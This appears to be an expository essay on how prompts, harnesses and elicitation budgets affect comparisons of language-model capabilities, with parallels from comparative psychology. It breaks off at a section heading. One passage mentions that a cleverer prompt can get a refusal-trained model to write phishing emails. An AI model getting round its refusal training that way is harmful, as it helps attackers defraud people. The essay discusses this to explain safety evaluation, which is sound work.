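# Comparing the capabilities of AI models that need different elicitation

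## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given, called the prompt. This skill lets it answer questions, translate and write software. People usually measure how good a model is at something by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it gets right. The count depends not only on the model but also on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and how long it may work. Sometimes a model shows an ability only after someone finds the wording or tools that suit it. This makes models hard to compare, because it is not obvious whose choice of wording, tools and working time the comparison should use.

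### Two models and three prompts

An evaluator tests two models, A and B, on 100 tasks with answers that anyone can check. She writes one prompt with neither model in mind, then develops one that suits A and another that suits B. She runs both models with all three prompts. The scores below are fictitious.

| Prompt | Tasks A solves | Tasks B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Common prompt | 40 | 60 |
| Prompt tailored to A | 80 | 58 |
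| Prompt tailored to B | 42 | 70 |

The question of which model is more capable has no answer until someone settles which prompts count. B does much better than A on the common prompt, but A solves 80 tasks to B's 70 when each model gets the prompt written for it. When both models get the prompt written for one of them, that model wins easily. Two people could accept all six scores and still disagree about the ranking. More careful testing would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about which prompts count.

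Asking which model is more capable without specifying a prompt is a little like asking which of two runners is faster without naming a distance. However, a sprint and a marathon measure different things, whereas the three prompts all ask for the same 100 answers. There may therefore be a single fact about A that the scores of 40, 80 and 42 all capture with varying accuracy, but we can't determine it from the table.

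Evaluators could publish the table without ranking the models. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) recommends something similar. It treats how a model's results vary with the phrasing of a request as information about the model, and proposes that evaluators report an "accessibility profile", arguing that accuracy under a single phrasing hides differences that matter. A profile is less misleading than a single number, but a person who has to pick one model must still decide which part of the profile matters to her.

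The table is also more complete than most evaluators can hope for, because someone searched for both A's prompt and B's. If the search had stopped after A's prompt, A would have appeared to lead by twenty tasks, 80 to 60, and half of that lead would have disappeared once someone searched as hard for B's. If nobody had searched at all, the table would have only its first row, and A would look like the weaker model.

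### The basic terms

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, then train it further on chosen examples or by rewarding the outputs they want. Two developers will rarely make the same choices in this process, which is one plausible reason a wording that suits one model may not suit another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

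A prompt can consist of the task alone, which researchers call "zero-shot" prompting. It can also include worked examples, which are similar tasks with their correct answers, to show the model what sort of answer the evaluator wants. This is called "few-shot" prompting. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "this" and "that", lists both among the common strategies, along with telling the model to play a role. Evaluators can have reasons for leaving examples out. The study tested models without them partly because people answer such questions without seeing any.

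Another common strategy is to have the model write out intermediate reasoning steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A system that answers at once offers a sugar cube, while one that reasons first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settles on a coffee bean as the better fit. Developers now train many models to reason like this without being asked, and evaluators can often set how much reasoning a model does.

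By itself, a language model only produces text. For it to repair a faulty program, other software must show it the files, run the commands it writes, return the results and determine when to stop. The software around a model during a test is called a harness, or a scaffold in many sources. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic among its parts. Harnesses differ in ways that are easy to overlook. On long tasks, for instance, some use "compaction", a method of preserving the information the task still needs as the record of the work grows, while others don't.

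A setup consists of the prompt, the harness, the tools, the reasoning setting and the time or compute budget. A common setup is one the evaluator uses unchanged for every model in the comparison, and a tailored setup is one she chooses or adapts for a particular model.

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques besides careful prompting: giving the model a command line or internet access, having it produce several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of it criticise one another. Elicitation sometimes includes further training. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes the aim as drawing out abilities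 to whatever level is relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which need not be the highest score obtainable. A model's elicitation budget is the effort that goes into finding a good setup for it (prompts tried, staff time, computing). The table does not show the elicitation budget behind the 80.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It usually leaves much of the setup open, so two models with scores on the same benchmark may not have taken the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four popular software packages present GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Two of the four packages include an instruction to think step by step. Two specify the exact form of the last line of the answer. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's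 output is, ranges from 0 in one package to 1 in another.

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. It normally shows a single number for each model, so whoever compiles it has already chosen one cell from each column of a table like the one above, usually the cell for the common setup. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, made that choice for a public collection of more than 70 evaluations. For consistency, they used model responses without any special elicitation. They note that such results may look like the fairest basis for comparison but still favour some models, because the prompt has its own biases. In the first row of the table, for example, the common prompt suits B better than A.

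### Who needs the comparison

A company choosing a model wants to know how each candidate will perform in its own business. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use evaluation reports. These buyers should compare models in the setup they will actually use. If a company's staff will type whatever occurs to them, the common prompt is probably the closest match to how they work, and B is the better choice. If the company employs an engineer to tune one prompt that it will reuse many times, it can get A's score of 80, but it should count the engineer's time as part of the price. The International Network gives similar advice under the heading of external validity, saying that a test of a model for a customer-facing application should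 resemble that application in its prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty.

A safety evaluator wants to know what a model could do for someone trying to get the most out of it. Suppose the 100 tasks are exercises in breaking into computer networks, and a regulator has decided that any model able to do 75 of them needs extra safeguards. Both models fall below that threshold under the common prompt, but A reaches it under its own prompt, and an attacker has no reason to stick to the common one. The AI Security Institute says it invests in elicitation mainly because evaluators may otherwise badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish. B's score of 70 is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody can be sure that the search for B's prompt found the best one.

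Even the safety evaluator cannot count every conceivable setup. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and the computing they can afford. A setup that took a well-funded laboratory three months to find is weak evidence of what an amateur could soon do. OpenAI asks for the "strongest credible" setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, but evaluators must largely decide for themselves which setups are credible.

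A scientist wants to know what the model has learned. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, start from the question of what cognitive competencies language models have, if any. A scientist with that question is interested in A's jump from 40 to 80 and may not much care which model is ahead. A may have been able to do the tasks all along, but the common prompt put an irrelevant obstacle in its way, such as an answer format that it handled badly. Or A's prompt may have supplied part of the solution, much as the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse once famous for arithmetic, unknowingly gave him the answers. The score is 80 in both cases, so the scientist needs further experiments to tell them apart. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, complains that AI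 researchers run too few such experiments. The buyer can ignore the matter as long as A keeps solving her tasks, but it will matter to her if the tasks change and the prompt stops working.

Guidance for evaluators has begun to reflect these differences of purpose. The International Network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading commercial products, such as the coding tool Claude Code, for finding out how far the best models can go. It warns that customising the harness for each model may tempt evaluators to tune it for a high score on that particular test. OpenAI draws much the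 same distinction between a "controlled comparison" and a claim about capability under strong elicitation, and wants evaluators who compare separately optimised setups to label the result accordingly. OpenAI has an interest in how these tests are run, since it makes some of the models and asks outside evaluators to run them at least once in its own harness, Codex.

It is sensible to standardise prompts when comparing models and tailor them when finding out what one model can do, but this division is less helpful to someone who wants to do both at once. For example, a regulator with enough staff to examine only one model closely may need to know whether A or B could do more if somebody tried to get the most out of each. Results from a common prompt don't show this. Results from tailored prompts show it only if the search for prompts was equally good for both models, and it is hard to say what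 would make the searches equally good, let alone check that they were.

### Why comparative psychology is relevant

Comparative psychologists have struggled with a version of this problem for over a century. They test different species, often including human children, to infer how their minds work. Their subjects differ in body, in senses and in what they want. Marmosets have claws where most other monkeys have fingernails, and most male marmosets cannot tell red from green. The subjects also cannot all take instructions in the same way. *Stimulus Roving and Flankers Affect Perceptual Learning of Contrast Discrimination*, a study of vision in macaque monkeys, notes that human volunteers in similar experiments knew what the task was, while the monkeys had to work it out through long conditioning, trial and error, and reward. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive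 Tests for Non-human Animals*, take it as obvious that a physically identical task does not guarantee a fair comparison between species. Parrish and Beran (2012), in *Thinking Animals*, warn that presenting several species with the same task does not amount to "giving the same test". Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, urge AI researchers to borrow the field's methods, so that they neither deny a model an ability it has nor credit it with one it lacks. The methods apply only in part, because language models have no bodies or appetites and can read instructions. But it is still doubtful whether A and B took the same test in the first row of the table, even though they received exactly the same words.

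## What it means for a model to have a capability

An evaluator needs to know what it would mean for model A to have an ability before judging whether the prompt tailored to A revealed that ability or supplied part of the solution.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how well someone does on a particular occasion. The terms come from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where competence meant a speaker's knowledge of her language and performance meant her use of it in actual situations. Performance doesn't always reflect competence, because people get distracted, change their plans in mid-sentence and run out of memory. One of Chomsky's examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". It means that the students recognised a boy, who pointed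 out a man. Few people can take this in at first reading, though it breaks no rule of English, and Chomsky attributes the difficulty to limited memory. A reader who untangles the phrase with pencil and paper hasn't learned any new grammar by doing so, so she must have known the rules already.

Chomsky doubted that anyone would devise a test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical. Any proposed test would first have to agree with native speakers' intuitions in clear cases. Evaluators of language models have no such standard to check their tests against, so competence is harder to establish in a model than in an English speaker.

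In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to machines, mostly image classifiers. He draws on research on infants, who may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing of gravity. When psychologists staged puppet shows for infants, the infants stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Firestone argues that a machine's strange mistakes can mislead in the same way. Some image classifiers confidently label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But these classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a few labels to choose from, people agreed with the machine more often than chance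 would predict.

Removing an obstacle can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone considers this better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, their vocal tract. He concedes that Nim might conceivably have succeeded on an even more accommodating test. This is a weakness of the method, because an evaluator can always suspect that a test she hasn't thought of would reveal the ability.

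Chomsky and Firestone both describe competence as knowledge, but it is debatable whether a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this problem by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The capacity need not resemble a person's, so a model that had learned a general method of addition unlike any taught in schools would still be competent at addition.

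A test score can overstate or understate what someone knows, as when a student passes by cheating or fails because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers look almost exclusively for overstated ability. Researchers do have reason to look for it. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes if the two shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. But scores can also understate what a model has learned. Some small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a general method and still did badly on new sums for a while, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

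The standard of success may itself be wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social support. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A model that failed those items might have understood them as well as most people do.

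Millière and Rathkopf's definition depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions". A quiet room presumably counts for the anxious student, but a copy of the answers does not, even though it would raise her score.

### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have often analysed ability in terms of trying. On this view, a woman sitting on a beach can swim if she would swim were she to try. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. They start from a simpler view, which they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some conditions. These conditions include the prompt and everything else outside the model's architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

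Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added the numbers. They therefore propose that a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was attempting X.

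Harding and Sharadin check whether a model is attempting a task (in a sense that doesn't imply will or desire) by changing the input. If the model is adding 23 and 34, its output should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the evaluator replaces the plus sign with "plus". A model instructed to output 57 fails this check because it also outputs 57 for 24 and 34. The evaluator runs many items under several setups, discards every output that doesn't qualify as an attempt, and calculates how often the rest are right.

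This account fits refusals well. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines to write phishing emails scores zero on a test of writing them, but it may write excellent ones when a cleverer prompt gets past the refusal. According to Harding and Sharadin, such training mostly changes whether the model tries. They also think worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They conclude that a fair comparison should give each model the conditions under which its attempts succeed most often, even if the prompts differ. In the table, this would put A ahead by 80 to 70, provided all the successes came from genuine attempts.

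Critics of the older analysis point to people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin consider a model with safety training so thorough that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would produce hate speech if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can. They propose an amendment, borrowed from recent work on human ability, under which the model can produce hate speech only if some action is practically available to it that would typically produce hate speech if the model tried it. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. That likelihood depends on the prompt, so the amendment makes the capability harder to separate from the setup.

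The check for attempts has problems too. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so there may be no harmless change to make. A referee of the paper pointed out that it is unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to be sure the model isn't reciting a memorised answer. If a model makes a recognisable attempt at only five items out of 100, getting all five right shows little. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour will sometimes fit several explanations, and that evaluators may then have to examine the model's internal workings.

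### Is success under some prompt enough?

The simpler view has an argument behind it that is easy to find convincing:

1. A prompt does not change the model, whose parameters are the same before and after the test.
2. A model's capabilities depend only on the model.
3. A model that reliably succeeds at a task under some prompt has, under that prompt, the capability to do the task.
4. Therefore the model also has the capability under every other prompt, including those with which it fails.

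Prompting does not change a model's parameters, but whether capabilities depend only on the model is partly a question of what counts as the model. Shanahan (2024) notes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that, strictly speaking, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) to probabilities for the next one, and that it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. Harding and Sharadin treat this function as the model and everything around it as conditions, but they regard the choice as largely conventional. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as a language model plus its harness. A better harness can therefore make an agent more capable while the model inside it stays the same.

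Inferring capability from success is more doubtful, because the success may be due to the prompt. The clearest example is a prompt that contains an answer key to all 100 tasks. The model scores 100 by finding the right line and copying it, which is good evidence that it can look things up, but not that it can solve the tasks without the key. It would even pass a careless check of whether it is attempting the tasks, since its output changes when the evaluator swaps one listed task for another and stays the same when she rewords a task. She could detect the copying only by testing the model on a task missing from the key.

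Suppose the prompt contains complete instructions for long multiplication, in steps that never involve more than two digits. The model then multiplies numbers it has never seen, and its outputs qualify as attempts in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so on their account it can multiply. A sceptic could reply that the evaluator has just taught it to multiply, and that beforehand it could only follow instructions. To decide between these explanations, the evaluator can remove the instructions and ask the model how to multiply. If it writes out the same steps, it probably had the method already. If it can't, but follows an invented procedure equally well, the sceptic's explanation is better.

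Pen and paper are a different kind of help. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a mathematical problem in her head but solves it at once on paper. The paper stores her intermediate results but doesn't supply the method, so her success is good evidence that she understands the problem. An employer who needs mental arithmetic may still prefer someone else. A chain of thought is similar in that the model writes every line of it.

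Retraining a model on the task undermines the argument's opening claim, because it changes the parameters. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new model. Firestone, however, treats retraining as a way to learn what the original model could do. He describes image classifiers that labelled a cat with the skin texture of an elephant "elephant". After researchers trained such networks on images in which texture gave no clue to the object, the networks classified by shape. Firestone infers that the original networks could have used shape, but their training had not required it. The result is equally consistent with the retraining having created the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if the ability can be produced with very little computing relative to the original training, that is indirect evidence that the model already had it.

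### The problem of unlimited help

If evaluators may give whatever help they like, almost every model can do almost everything. They can supply an answer key for any task with a fixed list of items. If a task has endless items but a computer program can solve them, evaluators can break the program into tiny operations, such as comparing two symbols or copying one, and have a harness present these to the model one at a time and store the results. A model that gets each operation right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 of them without a mistake only 37% of the time. But if the harness has the model do each operation three times and takes the majority answer, the figure rises above 99%, assuming the mistakes are independent. More simply, evaluators could put the finished program in the harness and let the model start it.

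This leaves only the tasks that nobody knows how to do. On all the others, A and B would both score 100, as would a much weaker model. The simpler view that Harding and Sharadin criticise therefore makes claims about capability nearly uninformative. Their own account faces much the same objection, because a model that faithfully follows someone else's method passes their check. They suggest that especially complex scaffolding amounts to a new model, but a paragraph of instructions is not especially complex.

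One possible limit is to count only help that also works on new items. This rules out giving the model the answer key, as well as prompts that succeed only by luck. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each, so it should get about 25 right. If an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts and each produces a fresh set of guesses, the best prompt will score close to 40 by luck, but only about 25 on new questions.

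What counts as a new test item is not always clear. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, lists "approximate retrieval" among the reasons why scores can overstate a model's ability: it may piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data without having seen the question itself. Some tasks also have so few possible items that a model could in principle memorise them all, such as the sums of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a giant lookup table is competent at addition, because it fails on novel cases. Harding and Sharadin, however, think it fair to say that a man who has memorised every existing Ming vase has the ability to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by testing three-digit sums, but she has then decided that she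 cares about addition in general. A model may also succeed on new items because the prompt contains a method or the harness contains a calculator.

Evaluators could credit a model with an ability only if eliciting it takes less than a set amount of effort. Such a limit would at least be easy to state, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing needed to bring out an ability by retraining might measure how difficult it is to elicit. Effort matters to the buyer and the safety evaluator, but it is a poor guide to whether the ability belongs to the model. Pasting in an answer key takes almost no effort, even though the key supplies the answers. Finding a short phrase that elicits the ability may take months, even if the phrase contains no help with the tasks. Once someone publishes the phrase, others can use it without repeating the search.

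The remaining candidate is the information in the prompt, meaning how much the prompt contributes to the solution beyond what the model could have supplied itself. Length is a bad measure of this. A key to 100 multiple-choice questions takes up 100 letters, and instructions for long multiplication fit in a paragraph, while a page of encouragement contains nothing about multiplication. Evaluators can't determine the contribution from the prompt alone, but they can look for signs of it, for example by giving the same prompt to another model. In the table, A's prompt doubled A's score but did not help B. If the prompt had contained the answers or a usable method, B would probably have benefited too.

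None of these limits is enough alone. A sensible evaluator would test on new items, exclude prompts that supply the method being tested, and report the resources used for elicitation separately. She would still have to use judgement in some cases, such as when a hint names the right method without explaining it.

### Capability as a function of the setup

Capability can also be defined as a function instead of a single quantity. Let *p*(*M*, *s*) be the proportion of new tasks that model *M* solves under setup *s*. The capability of *M* is then the function *p* over all setups, and the columns of the table are small samples of it. The different views of capability correspond to different ways of using this function. Someone who thinks that success under some prompt is enough takes its highest value over every possible setup. That value approaches 100% for almost any model, because some setups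 provide unlimited help. A leaderboard with a common setup reports the function's value for that setup.

A second function accounts for the elicitation budget. Let *q*(*M*, *b*) be the score on new tasks of the best setup an evaluator can expect to find for *M* with budget *b*. The ranking may depend on *b*, as in the table, where B leads before any search and A leads afterwards. B might lead again if both searches went on for another month. A is more capable than B without qualification only if *q*(A, *b*) is higher than *q*(B, *b*) at every budget.

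This way of speaking suits the buyer, whose business largely fixes the setup and the budget. It also lets a safety evaluator state her claim precisely, for instance that no setup she could find in two weeks got the model to solve more than 75 tasks. But she gives up a ranking that holds for every purpose. If two models' curves cross, neither model is simply better, and any single score depends on how much weight she gives each setup.

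She can also no longer use competence to explain why a model succeeds, or to predict how it will do under untested setups. Past scores are no help in predicting the score under a new setup unless something connects them. If A has learned a general method, it should continue to succeed when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the method, but it may not if it has learned a shortcut. Either could produce the same scores under every setup tested so far.

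The function also doesn't distinguish an answer key from a quiet room, since both are setups and both may have high values. An evaluator can exclude the answer key, but her reason will be that success with a key shows little about the model's own ability to do the tasks, so she will again be relying on competence to decide which scores to count.

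## Species-fair tasks in comparative psychology

When comparative psychologists adapt a test to an animal, they risk giving away the answer instead of just removing distractions. They have often needed further experiments to find out what an adaptation did.

### Identical and species-fair tasks

Researchers adapt a species-fair task to each species' senses, body, motives and experience so that it tests the same ability in all of them. An identical task instead uses the same apparatus, procedure and reward for every species.

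Suppose a researcher wants to compare memory in dogs and pigeons. She hides food under one of three coloured cups, makes the animal wait, and lets it choose. Dogs distinguish fewer colours than pigeons, so a dog that chooses the wrong cup may have forgotten the colour or may never have seen a difference. She could mark the dogs' cups with smells instead. *Challenges and promises of big team comparative cognition* (Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues, 2025) recommends such changes, since a memory test may need sights for one species and sounds or smells for another. But the dogs may then have an easier test, because the three smells may be easier to tell apart than the three colours.

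Goto (2025) considers it impossible to give different species exactly the same task. The realistic aim is for each version to manipulate comparable variables, even if the apparatus differs. Timing and rewards may have to differ too. Alessandroni and colleagues point out that a 15-minute gap between trials may suit a fish in an aquarium but not a monkey in a testing box, and that human infants will work for attractive pictures while other animals may want food or company.

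Differences in experience are easier to overlook. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that young chimpanzees, given the same screen and numerals as human adults, beat them at remembering where the numerals had appeared before the computer masked them. Goto recounts that people did as well as the chimpanzee or better once Cook and Wilson gave them adequate practice.

### Varying the conditions instead of equating them

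A day without food is a greater hardship for a rat than for a fish, so depriving both for a day won't make them equally hungry, and it is hard to say what would. This was a problem for the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who claimed in *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1965) that the intelligence of animals from fish to monkeys differs in kind and not only in degree. Critics could reply that his fish had simply been less hungry than his rats. He therefore varied hunger instead of trying to equate it, a method he called control by systematic variation.

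*The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) compares how long rats and African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, keep responding after experimenters stop providing food. Rats trained to run down an alley for food typically persist longer if they found it on a random half of the training trials than if they found it every time. But mouthbreeders trained to strike a target for food persisted longer if they had received it every time. This was true whether the experimenters kept the fish moderately hungry or much hungrier.

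Bitterman did not need to know which level of hunger in a fish matches a given level in a rat. If the fish show their pattern at every level tested, they also show it at the matching one, provided it lies within the range tested. But two levels cover a narrow range, and hunger is only one possible explanation. The fish may also have found the task more tiring or the food less attractive, and Bitterman proposed checking such factors in the same way. The ranking of the fictitious models A and B would fail such a check because it changes with the prompt.

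Systematic variation requires many experiments because the factors may interact, and six factors with three levels each make 729 combinations. Bitterman accepted that researchers would test only a sample of them and might miss the one that mattered. He suggested using the evolutionary tree to reduce the number of experiments. If rats and monkeys show an effect that intensive research has failed to find in goldfish and pigeons, fewer experiments should be enough to conclude that turtles lack it too. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from a failure to find an effect that is unreliable even in the species that shows it. Rats that go on practising a choice long after mastering it sometimes learn the reverse choice faster, but more often they don't, so two experiments that found no such effect in fish were weak evidence that fish lack it.

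A critic can always name a combination of test conditions that nobody has tried. This helped Euan Macphail defend his null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ from one another in intelligence.

### Elephants and mirrors

To test whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, researchers put a mark on a part of its body it can't see directly, such as its forehead, and watch whether it uses the mirror to touch the mark. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants failed this test, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food.

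Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that elephants had failed earlier because the mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks. They installed an elephant-proof mirror 244 cm square at the Bronx Zoo and let three adult females, Happy, Maxine and Patty, touch it and try to look behind it. The elephants spent between 19% and 50% of the observed time close to the open mirror, compared with at most 3.3% when it was covered. Maxine once used her trunk to pull her ear slowly towards the glass.

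A keeper then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other, in case the elephants could feel or smell the paint. While at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, Happy touched her head on or near the white cross 12 times and never touched the invisible one. Maxine and Patty touched neither. Happy ignored the marks in all her later tests, including one held two months later.

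The larger mirror did not change the ability tested, since the elephants could still find the mark only by connecting the reflection with their own bodies. But the evidence that the small mirror had been an obstacle is weak. If one elephant in three passes whatever the size of the mirror, two elephants will both fail about 44% of the time. The experiment also lacked a control in which the elephants wore the white cross while the mirror was covered. Plotnik and colleagues could not run it because they could not separate the elephants, and a companion might have drawn attention to the mark. They argue that the later failures are at least evidence against smell or touch as the explanation.

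To pass the mark test, an elephant must also care about the mark. Plotnik and colleagues point out that elephants throw dust and mud over themselves, so a small patch of paint may not matter to them. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success in a novel transfer task*, avoided this problem by not using a mirror. An elephant had to step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to an experimenter, which was possible only if she stepped off the mat first. The elephants stepped off more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. This task suits an animal that has little interest in its reflection, but it tests a different ability, because an elephant could pass it without recognising herself in a mirror.

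### Chimpanzees and what others see

Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees preferred a person facing them to one with her back turned. But they mostly failed to distinguish a person with a bucket over her head from one holding a bucket beside hers, or a person with a blindfold over her eyes from one with a blindfold over her mouth. The results suggested that the chimpanzees responded to the direction a person's body faced rather than to what she could see.

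Begging from humans may be a poor test of whether chimpanzees know what others can see. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), Brian Hare and his co-workers noticed that almost all the negative laboratory results came from tests in which chimpanzees had to communicate cooperatively with people, while many of the more promising observations from the wild involved chimpanzees competing with one another. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues therefore had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. In the important trials, the subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. The subordinates often got the hidden piece. They might have been avoiding whichever piece the dominant went for, so in some trials the experimenters gave them a small head start, which forced them to choose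 before the dominant came in. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the tests with seven chimpanzees and confirmed that subordinates ended up with more of the hidden food. They point out that this would happen anyway, because once the dominant takes the visible piece and leaves, the subordinate can safely collect the other. The important measure is therefore which piece the subordinate goes for first. Hare and colleagues had two experimenters agree, without video, on where the animal seemed to be heading. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli instead recorded which piece it first reached for or touched, and found no consistent preference for the hidden one. Some individuals tended to approach the hidden piece first, but they did so just as readily when the barrier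 did not block the rival's view, so they may have liked eating beside a barrier.

The disagreement continued. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) had already reported that subordinates were more willing to approach food if the dominant had not seen anyone hide it. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) again found that subordinates preferred food hidden from the dominant. In a 2008 review of the research, Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees understand perception and goals in others, but that there was no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

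The move to competition probably did remove an obstacle, but among other changes, the other individual was now a chimpanzee rather than a person, and the subject took food instead of asking for it. The barrier also gave the subject a possible way to succeed without thinking about sight, which the begging test had not offered. An adapted task therefore needs its own controls, because the old ones were designed to exclude different explanations. Even if Hare and colleagues are right, knowing that a rival can't see a banana may not be quite the same ability as knowing that a person can't see a begging gesture.

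### Dogs and cleaner wrasse

Psychologists use the "invisible displacement" task to test whether animals and infants can keep track of things they can't see. An experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows that the container is empty. A subject that has kept track of the reward should look behind the screen. Dogs do this unreliably, and early researchers concluded that they couldn't track hidden objects. But as Voudouris and colleagues recount, the container distracted the dogs, and they tracked it instead of the reward. Corsin Müller and his co-workers demonstrated this in 2014 with an easier task, in which the dog can see where the reward goes. The dogs searched less accurately when the task included a container.

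The container is only a means of moving the reward, so removing it takes away an obstacle. But without it, the dog can see the reward go behind the screen. A dog that succeeds then has to remember the place, but not work out where an unseen reward must be, so its success does not prove that dogs could do the original task. Voudouris and colleagues base their view that dogs can track hidden objects on later studies that used several independent measures.

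Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish. Some of the larger fish live nearby and will wait, while visitors soon go elsewhere, so a cleaner that serves the visitor first can get two meals. Salwiczek and colleagues based a test on this in 2012. They offered an animal two plates that looked different but held the same food. One plate stood for the visitor, and the experimenter took it away if the animal ate from the other plate first. The other plate always stayed. Adult wrasse soon learned to start with the visitor's plate, and learned the reverse when the plates swapped roles. Most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orang-utans did no better than chance after 100 trials.

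Every species faced the same rule, but only the fish depend on it in the wild. Young wrasse, which have less experience with customers, did not solve the task as the adults did. The comparison between species resembles the row of the table in which both models receive B's prompt. In *Comparing species decisions in a dichotomous choice task* (2016), Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan gave monkeys a computer version, which removed the distraction of a human experimenter, and then made the task more relevant to primate ecology. The monkeys did as well as the fish originally had. The best strategy was still to choose the option that would otherwise disappear, so the changes seem to have removed obstacles without changing the ability tested. The results don't show that monkeys and wrasse are equal in that ability, because the researchers had not made a similar effort to improve the fish's scores.

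### The case for one standard task

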